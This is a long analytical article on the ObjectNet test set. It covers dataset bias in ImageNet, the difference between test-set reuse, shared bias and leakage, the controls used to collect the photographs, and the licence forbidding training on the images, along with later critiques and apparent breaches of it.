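# Andrei Barbu on benchmark overfitting, ObjectNet and test sets that may not be trained on

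## Dataset bias and three kinds of benchmark overfitting

Image classifiers are models that name the object in a photograph. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets, each with a scoring rule. A model learns from labelled images in a training set, and its score is its accuracy on separate images in a test set. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, was the most important benchmark for most of the 2010s.

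Andrei Barbu is a research scientist at MIT, in its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. In 2019 he, David Mayo, Boris Katz and others at MIT and IBM published ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 classes. Paid workers took the photographs at home, with the room, the object's pose and the camera angle chosen at random. The paper *ObjectNet* reported that classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the new test set. Barbu said in MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* that to learn how algorithms will do in the real world, we should test them on "images that are unbiased and ...". Those are two separate requirements, and the case for ObjectNet depends mainly on the images being unbiased.

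### Where ImageNet's photographs came from

*ImageNet* (Deng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the collection, which then held 3.2 million images sorted by the noun categories of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Most comparisons use a 1,000-class version made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how this version was built. For each class, the builders sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the queries in other languages, including Chinese and Spanish. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then saw the candidate images beside a definition of the class and marked those that showed an example of it. An image was included if it won a convincing majority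 of votes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query had already fixed the label, so the workers could only confirm or reject it.

The competition's 1,281,167 training images came from ImageNet. For testing, the organisers gathered further images by the same procedure and divided them at random into 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Most papers report scores on the validation images, which serve in practice as the test set. Builders of other benchmarks often gather a single pool and hold back a random part of it for testing. With either design, testing can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training images, but not that it relies on some regularity of the whole pool, because a random division leaves that regularity in both parts.

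### The argument from shared bias

A regularity of this kind is a dataset bias, which is something about how people gathered the data that helps to predict the label but may not hold elsewhere. Barbu and colleagues argue that people upload photographs of objects in typical places, poses and views, so training and test images taken from those uploads share the same regularities. A large model can use these to predict labels, even where people do not notice them. They conclude that a high test score does not show that the model will work on images from another source.

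Uploaders' habits are a plausible cause of the bias, but only part of it. Dan Gutfreund, a co-author at IBM, gave the example of dogs in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks*. People photograph them from the front or the side, in full view, on a couch or in a park, and seldom on a kitchen table. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt most of ImageNet's classes from LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, choosing images by their captions alone. In almost two-thirds of the classes the new images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 points on them. LAION's images also come from the web, so a habit of sharing tidy pictures cannot by itself explain why ImageNet's are so alike. Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to how ImageNet's images were selected,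 because its workers saw each picture before they voted and could favour stereotyped ones. A caption carries much less information about the picture, so choosing by caption distorts the selection less.

Researchers knew well before ObjectNet that models do worse when the regularities change. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking images with cars above images without them, averaged 53.4 on the dataset used for training and 27.5 on the others. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet and averaged 34.4 on the others. The cars differed between datasets, with mostly side views in Caltech-101 and many racing cars in ImageNet. Torralba and Efros listed four likely sources of bias: which images the collectors look for,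 how photographers frame objects, where labellers draw the line between categories, and which images represent "everything else".

They also trained a classifier to play "Name That Dataset", which means identifying which of twelve datasets an image comes from, using the image alone. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and three large web collections, and reached 84.7%. Twenty expert humans scored 45.4% on the same task, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. A tiny network of 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, so networks evidently pick up cues that people miss.

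Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the result to image resolution. The three collections differ in the native size of their images, and resizing everything to one format leaves faint traces of the original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content, the groups matched the three collections barely better than chance. This supports the claim about unnoticed cues but undercuts the use of the game to measure how far datasets differ in what they depict. Success at the game also doesn't prove that any benchmark score is too high, because a trace common to every image in a dataset cannot help a model tell one object in it from another unless the trace varies with the label.

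### Plates and pillows

Suppose that half the images in a dataset show plates and half show pillows, and that every photograph comes from a kitchen or a bedroom. Of the plates, 90% are in kitchens; of the pillows, 90% are in bedrooms. Now take a rule that ignores the object and answers "plate" for a kitchen and "pillow" for a bedroom. Its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

If the builders hold back a random part of the images as a test set, the rule scores 90% there too. A bigger test set does not help: with 50,000 images the margin of error shrinks to about a quarter of a point, around a number that has nothing to do with recognising plates. But if the collectors assign the room at random, the accuracy becomes

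0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5,

the same as tossing a coin. Random assignment of this kind is a control, a routine device in experimental science.

Real classifiers presumably use both sources of evidence. A classifier that recognises the object itself in 60% of images and relies on the room in the rest would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% on the ordinary test set and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% on the controlled one. A rival that recognises the object in 85% of images and guesses at random in the rest would score 92.5% on both. The first classifier therefore ranks higher on the ordinary test set, even though it recognises the object in fewer images.

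The controlled score of 50% measures accuracy when the room carries no information about the object, which a user needs to know if the rooms may change. It does not predict accuracy in actual homes, where plates tend to be in kitchens and a household robot would be right to take the room into account.

### Reuse, shared bias and leakage

Benchmark overfitting, in the broad sense, means that a model's score overstates the ability it is taken to measure. The term covers at least three different problems.

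One kind of overfitting comes from reusing the test set. Researchers try many variants of a model on the same test images and keep whichever scores best, so part of the winning score is luck with those images. A fresh test set from the same kind of source exposes this, because the luck does not carry over.

The fault in the plates example is shared bias. A fresh test set of that sort would not expose it, because the new plates would also be in kitchens, so controls are needed.

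Leakage occurs when the training set contains test images or near copies of them. The remedy is to search for duplicates. Barbu and colleagues mention a known overlap between ImageNet and a popular dataset of bird photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found about 800 near-duplicates, 8% of the test set, in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten classes. These had little effect on measured accuracy. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the copies, its accuracy *x* on the remaining images satisfies 0.93 = 0.92*x* + 0.08, so *x* is about 92.4%. Leakage is harder to rule out for newer models that learn from crawls of the whole web. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that evaluators no longer know what such a model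 was trained on.

Torralba and Efros had already distinguished reuse from bias. They called reuse "creeping overfitting", thought that changing or withholding test sets could cure it, and considered bias the deeper problem. Barbu and colleagues usually call their main complaint "bias". They reserve "overfitting" for models adjusted to one particular dataset, and propose to prevent it by periodically collecting a new version of ObjectNet. However, ObjectNet scores cannot separate the effects of reuse, bias and leakage, because its photographs were both new and controlled, and a drop in performance on them could in principle reflect all three. Determining how much of the drop comes from reuse requires other evidence.

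### How much of the drop is test-set reuse?

Recht and colleagues supplied that evidence in the year ObjectNet appeared. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, down to the source of the photographs and the instructions to the workers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

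L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of reusing the old test set. The second is distribution shift, the difference between D and D′. The third is sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images, too small to account for the drop.

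Later models lost less accuracy on the new test images than earlier ones did. If reuse were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because researchers had spent longer tuning them to the old images. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first guess is right) on the new images was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the leading model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely explanation and that distribution shift was the leading one, even though they had tried to avoid any shift. Small choices in selecting images had large effects. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points with images that 73% of workers on average had marked as showing the class, but rose by 2.1 points with images that 93% had marked. They left open that reuse might have lowered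 every model's accuracy by roughly the same amount, which their method would not detect.

Newer work makes it even less likely that reusing test sets has a large effect. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, in batches of 30 with different settings. From each batch they picked one model by its score on separate validation data and another by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set did inflate the score, but in 20 of 24 pairings of model and benchmark the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In nearly half the CIFAR-10 batches, both methods picked the same model. A research community tries far more than 30 settings in a decade, but *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical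 Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites larger-scale results from Kaggle, a host of machine-learning contests, where public leaderboards predicted the order of entries on hidden data well even with thousands of teams competing.

### Whether rankings carry over

Recht and colleagues also found the order of the models almost unchanged, and this is the best defence of ordinary benchmarks. They sketched a simple model of how that could come about. Give each classifier a skill *s*, let the difficulty of images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier's accuracy is then

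Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Harder images raise μ and lower every score, but the order of the classifiers depends only on *s*, so it does not change. This result does not apply to the plates example because its classifiers differ both in how well they recognise objects and in how much they rely on the room.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether rankings hold on a dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet, with 1,000 unrelated classes and noisy labels from web captions. Nine well-known network designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, though accuracies ran from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. However, each network was trained on ImageNot before being tested on it, so training and test images again shared a source. The result is good evidence that ImageNet identified the better designs, but it does not show how a network trained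 on one source performs on another.

ImageNet's ranking of models holds less well for images further from everyday photographs. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) compared 46 trained models on nine ecology tasks, using images from sources such as camera traps, drones and microscopes. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in their scores. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation was only 0.42, with a wide confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.65. Stevens estimates that the worse of two such models has the higher ImageNet accuracy about 30% of the time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet results are stronger evidence of which classifier is better than of how often a classifier will err on other images.

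Barbu's argument is about how often a classifier will err outside the benchmark, and on that question the defenders of rankings concede the point. His argument also holds if test-set reuse does no harm, since the room rule scores 90% even on a test set that nobody has used before. Even if reuse caused the entire 11-to-14-point drop that Recht and colleagues measured on ImageNet, a rough subtraction would leave about 26 to 34 points of ObjectNet's 40-to-45-point drop for other causes. Whether those causes are the room, the pose and the viewpoint depends on how the ObjectNet team took its photographs.

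## Collecting images with controls, and how classifiers scored on them

Barbu and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to take new photographs for ObjectNet, because nobody can assign a room or a pose to a picture that is already online. According to MIT News, the team spent three years developing the idea and an app to standardise the photographs, and another year gathering them.

### How a worker took a photograph

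The team started with a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55 that were hard to move, dangerous, alive, a threat to privacy or confusing (for example, workers could not agree on what an armband is). They removed another 52 found in too few homes, which left 313 classes.

A worker saw the names of ten objects and picked one that was available, or asked for ten more. The app offered scarce classes more often, which kept the classes fairly even, at about 160 images each. It described each object in one to four words and showed no example, because workers who saw a picture would have tended to choose objects that looked like it. The team supplied rough sketches only for forks and spoons, because workers disagreed so much about which face was which.

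The app then randomly assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations spread over a sphere. To show the rotation without showing the object, the app displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. One animation turned the box from the object's usual position to the required one, and another showed where to take the picture from. The box then appeared over the camera image, and the worker lined up the object with it. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, and workers earned an average of $10 an hour.

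Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but a typical class has only 160 images, so it lacks most of them. Random assignment can still break the link between object and room, but having so few images per class limits how finely anyone can analyse the scores.

### Rejected images and remaining biases

Workers sent in 95,824 images, 5,982 of them taking part, and the team kept 50,000 after checking every image by hand. In 23% of the submitted images, workers who lacked an object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Another 20% came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers share premises, so the same backgrounds would have recurred. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information, and some images had more than one fault. MIT News adds that some workers tried to help by labelling the object or setting it against a white background.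 The checkers were told to reject only clear violations, so that they would not remove pictures that people find hard.

Barbu and colleagues say they removed the photographs of screens because models classify them very easily. A better reason would have been that a picture on a screen is presumably a web photograph and so reflects the habits of web photographers. Removing images because models do well on them is risky for a controlled dataset, since it lowers scores whatever the cause of the models' success.

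The random draw also determined only what the app asked for. Workers could match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are easier to turn or prop up than others, so pose still depends partly on class. Rejections may have unbalanced the rooms and viewpoints too. Within a room, workers decided where to put the object and how much clutter to leave around it. All the objects are movable indoor things, neither very large nor very small. Some classes have typical colours, and workers held some kinds of object more than others. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, noted that the method introduces this last bias, because workers often have to hold an object to get it into an odd pose. The team conceded the point in its reply but argued that such cues help models little.

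The objects in ObjectNet also differ from those in ImageNet. Many of the photographs come from outside the United States, and MIT News mentions ripe oranges that are green and clothing of unfamiliar shapes. A classifier could misidentify a green orange regardless of the room or the angle.

### The 2019 scores

The team tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. All were top performers of their day: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). Their accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. The drop was about the same for top-1 accuracy as for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the classifier's first five guesses. ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy was 29% overall, but it was 60–80%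 for plungers, safety pins and drills, and under 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates. Newer classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap between the two stayed much the same.

In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the drop with five ImageNet-trained networks, each of which scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the full ImageNet test set. They also tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and it scored 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ObjectNet. The 2019 result is therefore best read as a finding about networks trained on ImageNet.

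### Whether the controls explain the drop

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three controls and support this with a breakdown of ResNet-152's scores. For each class they calculated accuracy in each room, sorted the rooms from best to worst, and averaged across classes, so the "best room" could be the kitchen for one class and the bedroom for another. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The gap was about 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They add that if one chooses only the better-performing conditions, accuracy is "mostly restored" to its level on ImageNet. In their reply to NeurIPS, they make the stronger claim that accuracy reached that of humans on a subset of ObjectNet with the same biases as ImageNet. One NeurIPS reviewer accepted the restored accuracy as evidence against other main causes of the drop, such as lighting.

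The three gaps add up to 50 points, but this total can't be compared directly with the drop of 40 to 45, because each gap runs from the worst condition to the best and the overall score of 29% lies somewhere between. If it lies halfway in each case, the best room adds 7.5 points, the best rotation 10 and the best viewpoint 7.5, which brings ResNet-152 to 54%. If the effects multiply instead of adding, the result is about 62%. Its score on the same classes in ImageNet was roughly 70%. On this rough arithmetic, which is not in the paper, the gaps could account for most of the drop if they were entirely real.

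They are probably not. Choosing the conditions in which a model does best must raise its score, on ImageNet as much as on ObjectNet, so restoring the score that way is partly circular. It would be fairer to choose images that resemble ImageNet's without looking at the scores. The reply seems to describe doing this, while the paper describes selecting by performance, and neither explains how the team picked the images.

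Sorting the conditions separately for each class also turns chance into a gap. An overlap class has 164 images on average, or about 41 per room. Suppose the room makes no difference at all, and ResNet-152 is right 29% of the time everywhere. Its measured accuracy in one room then has a standard error of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071,

or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of four such measurements exceeds the lowest by 2.06 standard errors on average, which is 14.6 points. Very easy and very hard classes fluctuate less, so the average over all classes would be nearer 13. The same calculation for the other controls gives the last column of this table.

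| Control | Conditions | Images per class in each condition | Reported gap (points) | Gap from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 4 | 41 | 15 | 13–15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 15 | 9–10 |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | 20 | well over 50 |

Chance could thus produce nearly all of the reported gap for rooms and more than half of the gap for viewpoints. For rotations the estimate is far too large, because with only three images per rotation, a classifier will often get every image right in its best rotation and every image wrong in its worst. The team must have calculated its 20-point gap differently, perhaps by pooling rotations, but the paper describes the procedure too briefly to tell. The paper does note that some rotations have few images per class.

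A better check would be to rank the conditions on half of the images and measure accuracy on the other half, where high scores due to chance would not recur. The team has published the annotations for each image, so anyone could do this. Barbu and colleagues also defend the controls by pointing out that further training on ObjectNet images helped less than such training does on other datasets.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) provides cleaner evidence about rotation. Abbas and Deny placed computer models of 17 objects on fixed backgrounds and rotated them about one axis at a time. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. Unusual poses lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 points across 38 networks, and by 14.5 points for the best network. The objects and backgrounds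 were the same in both conditions, so the pose must be responsible. On footage of real objects, filmed by people walking around them, average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on the new ImageNet test set built by Recht and colleagues. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk around an object don't capture its most unusual views. ObjectNet's workers did turn objects onto their sides and upside down, so rotation probably explains a substantial share of the drop, though how large a share is unknown. The evidence that the room contributed is much weaker.

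### Whole scenes or single objects

Another possible cause is the number of objects in each picture. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ImageNet's photographs usually show a single object close up, while ObjectNet's often show several. A classifier that gives one label may then correctly name an object other than the labelled one and be marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe ObjectNet's images as highly centred, rarely obstructed and in many cases not very cluttered. Borji acknowledged that he had not measured the clutter.

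Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images in the overlap classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on whole images, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Compared with the scores published in 2019, however, the gain was only about 10 to 15 points, because Borji's networks did worse on whole images than the MIT team's had. He did not have access to the team's code, and he suspected that it processed the test images in some way that improved the scores. He estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ObjectNet and ImageNet. He concluded that ObjectNet was still a hard and useful test.

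The objection is good, but cropping changes several things at once. It shows where the object is, makes the object larger and removes most of the background. Suppose a network relies on kitchen backgrounds to recognize plates and is given a photo of a plate in a bedroom. Cropping out the bedroom will help it, and the gain then supports Barbu's account of the drop as much as Borji's.

Cropping also makes recognition easier in general. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) used ten classes from another dataset, MS COCO. A network trained and tested on whole images scored 66.9%, and one trained and tested on only the object boxes scored 78%. A fair comparison would therefore require cropping ImageNet's images too.

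Taesiri and colleagues came close to doing so. They gave each network 324 versions of every image, at different sizes and positions, and counted the image as recognised if any version produced the right label. ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, rose from 76% to 97% on ImageNet and from 36% to 77% on ObjectNet, so the gap halved from 40 points to 20. These scores are generous upper limits, because ObjectNet has only 313 classes and 324 different guesses would be certain to include the right one. Even so, no network trained on ImageNet reached 80% on ObjectNet.

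They also found that the useful part of an ObjectNet picture is usually in the middle. Classifiers scored up to 23 points higher on versions centred there than on versions centred elsewhere, compared with a difference of at most about 5 points for ImageNet. They put this down to the long, narrow format of phone photographs. Enlarging the centre raised the scores of all the ImageNet-trained networks, but not CLIP's. The object's size and position in the frame are therefore a fourth influence on the scores, one that ObjectNet's collectors did not randomise.

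Borji also found wrong labels while drawing his boxes, including those of a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Other images had labels that were hard to tell apart, such as "bath towel" and "full sized towel" or "padlock" and "combination lock", and he could identify some objects only by reading the text on them. The 2021 paper calls this inspection "somewhat anecdotal" and gives no error rate, so it is unknown how much the bad labels lowered scores. They would have to be very common to explain a large part of the drop.

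Borji's later paper repeats the cropping result and again finds that networks do far worse on ObjectNet. He also asked for a better measurement of how well people do on single objects, which the MIT group has since supplied. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) used cropped images and still found that people outperform models.

### Spoken captions and hidden objects

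The team later used the photographs for other tasks. For *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021), Palmer, Rouditchenko and colleagues, including Barbu and Katz, asked Mechanical Turk workers to describe each picture aloud, as if to someone who could not see it. They collected one spoken caption for each of 50,273 images. The workers received the pictures in random order, which was another control. If one person had described all the measuring cups, a model could have learned to recognise that person's microphone.

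In the test, a model matches captions to images among 1,000 candidates. It succeeds if the right match is among its first ten choices, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. Palmer and colleagues took a model trained on Places Audio, a collection of 400,000 spoken descriptions of ordinary web photographs. It succeeded 73.5% of the time on Places Audio and 11.8% on Spoken ObjectNet. Further training on Spoken ObjectNet raised the latter figure to 21.4% when the part of the model that processes images stayed fixed, as ObjectNet's licence requires, and to 40.3% when that part could change too.

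To show that the controls were responsible, and not just the move to a new dataset, Palmer and colleagues trained more models on equal amounts of data from each source. With an image network pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen, the success rate was 27.9% for Spoken ObjectNet and 36.2% for Places. Without pretraining, the rates were 12.8% and 14.2%. They infer that the two datasets are about equally hard to learn from, and that ObjectNet is harder only for models with biases from other data. This is decent evidence that the visual features learned from ImageNet suit ObjectNet badly. It doesn't show that room, rotation and viewpoint are the cause, because framing or unfamiliar objects could have the same effect. Also, when both models do poorly, there is less room for a difference between them.

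The collection later grew to more than 100,000 captions. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), an account of competitions for the United States Department of the Air Force, mentions a subset with five captions per image, intended for a contest in describing pictures.

The NeurIPS reviewer who pointed out the bias from held objects also complained that ObjectNet did not vary occlusion (something in front of an object hiding part of it). In 2019 the authors promised to add occlusion and clutter to the next version. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most existing datasets of partly hidden objects add the obstruction artificially, and that models adapted to this fairly easily in preliminary experiments. Real obstructions were harder for them, probably because it is harder to see where the obstruction ends and the object begins. The team planned to control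 how much of the object is hidden and whether the hidden part includes its most distinctive features.

As of December 2026, the team does not appear to have released the occlusion set. Meanwhile, other researchers have taken up the problem. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), from a group at Duke University and the University of Missouri, describes occlusion as a real-world condition in which deep networks still struggle.

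## A test set that nobody may train on

Random rooms, poses and viewpoints remove biases that Barbu and colleagues had thought of. They also limited how anyone may use the photographs, to guard against biases they had missed.

### The licence and the red border

ObjectNet is a test-set-only dataset: the team published images for scoring models but no matching training set. Its terms of use, in *objectnet / LICENSE* on the model and dataset sharing site Hugging Face, add two clauses to Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, a standard licence that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its authors. ObjectNet "may never be used to tune the parameters of any model", and anyone who posts single images online must include the one-pixel red border that the team put around each picture. Companies may use the dataset as freely as academics. The team could set these terms because it owns the photographs,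 whereas people who build datasets from the web usually don't own theirs.

The 2019 paper rules out updating a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the images "for any reason". The ban therefore covers fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a little new data) as well as training from scratch.

Barbu and colleagues collected the test images separately so that the images would not share a training set's biases. They also point out that people cope with a new dataset without practising on it, and they hope the rule against training on the test set will encourage methods that do the same.

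Without the ban, anyone could divide ObjectNet at random, train on one half and test on the other, and the training and test images would again come from the same source. Earlier research had found that models do well on a new dataset after seeing only a few of its images per class. Barbu and colleagues take this as a sign that models quickly pick up the new dataset's biases. ObjectNet's controls already protect against a link between object and room, so the ban matters most for the regularities that remain in the photographs, such as typical colours.

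The red border is meant to keep test images out of training sets. ImageNet's overlap with Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs, had already cast doubt on some results. Anyone assembling a training set who finds an image with a red border should suspect that it belongs to a test set, and can use a reverse image search to identify which one. Testers remove the border just before showing the image to a model. The team wants every computer vision dataset to use the same mark.

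### The team's exception to its own ban

Barbu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on ObjectNet in what they called a one-time exception. They wanted to show that the dataset was hard because of its controls, not because of some quirk that a model could learn from a few examples. They retrained only the last layer of the ResNet-152 they had already tested. Top-1 accuracy rose as follows.

| ObjectNet images per class | 113 overlap classes | All 313 classes |
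|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | not reported |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy by 10 points on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, compared with an average of about 37 points on 11 other datasets surveyed by Kornblith and colleagues.

The two figures have different starting points. The 37 points seem to be the gain from one image per class to eight, because Barbu and colleagues explain the smallest gains in the survey by saying that accuracy on those datasets was already above 60% after training on a single image. The 10 points are the gain from no images to eight, by a network that had already learned the same classes from ImageNet and so had less left to learn. The test on all 313 classes is fairer, because 200 of them were new to the network. Even if its accuracy there started at zero, eight images per class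 added only 23 points, and 64 added just 8 more. ObjectNet seems unusually hard to learn from, although the comparison doesn't account for its large number of classes.

The paper also calls the gains "small", which is less convincing. With 64 images per class, ResNet-152 closed about half the gap between its original 29% and the roughly 70% it scored on the same classes in ImageNet. Some of that gain may have come without the model learning anything about ObjectNet. If the old layer had 1,000 possible answers and the new one had only 113, that change alone would have ruled out many wrong answers. The paper doesn't say how many answers either layer allowed.

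One would expect slow learning if the controls were responsible, because a class can appear in 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation, and eight photographs cover at most eight of them. But small objects, cluttered scenes and pairs of labels that are hard to tell apart would also slow learning. The experiment is better at ruling out simple explanations, such as a tint common to all the phone pictures, which a retrained layer could probably have corrected for. To isolate the effect of the controls, the team would have needed a second set of photographs of the same objects, taken by the same workers but without instructions about room or pose. The paper reports no comparison of how fast a network learns from the two kinds of photograph.

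Retraining the last layer also leaves most of the network untested. That layer only weighs up features that earlier layers have extracted from the image. If those features change completely when a chair lies on its side, new weights can't repair them, but training the earlier layers might. This could matter a great deal, because the success rate of Palmer and colleagues' model on Spoken ObjectNet nearly doubled when they let its image part change too. Barbu and Katz were co-authors, so that experiment was in effect a second exception to the ban. Outsiders need the team's permission to repeat either experiment or to fine-tune a whole classifier, so the licence makes one of the main arguments for the controls hard to check.

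### Choosing models by their score

The licence doesn't stop a researcher from testing many models on ObjectNet and keeping the best, because this tunes no parameters.

Luck adds little to the winning score on a test set of this size. Suppose that 30 equally good classifiers each recognise half of the 18,574 images in the overlap classes. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 18,574) ≈ 0.0037,

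or 0.37 percentage points. The best of 30 independent scores is on average 2.04 standard errors above the true value, which is about three-quarters of a point. For the best of 1,000 it is 1.2 points. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller still.

A more serious problem is that researchers can learn which techniques raise scores on ObjectNet in particular. A researcher could make a classifier enlarge the centre of each picture, which helped in Taesiri and colleagues' tests, and report a better score without breaking the licence. The classifier would still be no better at recognising objects in odd poses.

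Barbu and colleagues propose replacing ObjectNet regularly. This would remove the luck, but enlarging the centre would still give an advantage if workers again used phones and put the object in the middle. The workers' pay need not be an obstacle. At a minute and a half per photograph and $10 an hour, the 95,824 submissions would have cost about $24,000, excluding the app, the marketplace's fees and the checking of every image by hand. Yet in March 2026 the website of Barbu and colleagues still described the same 50,000 images.

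### Web crawls and copies

A company that crawls the web for training images may collect ObjectNet pictures without noticing. The border helps only if the company checks for it. A program can easily detect a solid red edge in an original file, but shrinking a large photograph may blur a one-pixel line beyond recognition, and cropping removes it. Barbu and colleagues overstated when they wrote that a reverse image search could reveal whether a picture is in "any training set anywhere", because a search engine finds only what it has indexed, and many companies keep their training data private.

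ObjectNet's safeguards seem to survive when people copy it in good faith. Hugging Face hosts two versions for users of timm, a library of image models. Both are gated, so users must share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading the files, which should also keep out simple crawlers. The full-resolution version keeps the border. According to a note beside Barbu and colleagues' explanation of the border, it is two pixels wide in the original files, contrary to the licence. Hugging Face's *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)* describes how the uploader made the smaller version by removing the border, resizing the images and adding back a one-pixel border.

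### Researchers who trained on ObjectNet anyway

The clearest apparent breaches come from work on class-incremental learning, in which a model learns new classes in batches and must not forget the old ones. In *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023) recommended ObjectNet as a benchmark. They reasoned that ImageNet was useless for testing models that had already trained on it, and that ObjectNet contained images such models could not handle. They then split the images from 200 ObjectNet classes into training and test sets, and trained models on the training set. The paper doesn't mention ObjectNet's licence, which was written to prevent this.

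One of their methods is a borderline case. It leaves the trained network unchanged, runs each class's training images through it, and averages the resulting features. A new image gets the label of the class whose average it most resembles. This is not training in the usual sense, but the averages serve as the parameters of the classifier's final layer. The licence's word "tune" might allow the method, but the paper's wording seems to exclude it.

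The method reached 53.6% on the 200 classes. When Zhou and colleagues first adapted the network to a batch of ten classes, the best technique raised the figure to 56.6%, but adjusting every parameter lowered it to 48.3%. Adaptation helped even less on four of the six other datasets they tried, so the 3-point gain is not evidence that ObjectNet is unusually resistant to fine-tuning. The results also do not show what training a whole network on all the classes would achieve, since the adaptation used only ten.

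*Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) also uses 200 ObjectNet classes, and *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (Fu, Lou and Yu, 2026) lists ObjectNet among four "widely used" datasets for such work.

In *VisDA-2021 Competition*, Bashkirova, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) announced a contest to adapt ImageNet-trained models to pictures from several other datasets, including ObjectNet. Under the rules, teams had two weeks in the final phase to train on the test images without their labels. ObjectNet's licence has no exception for unlabelled images. The organisers may have had permission, since one of them worked at the MIT-IBM laboratory that helped to create ObjectNet, but their announcement mentions neither permission nor the licence.

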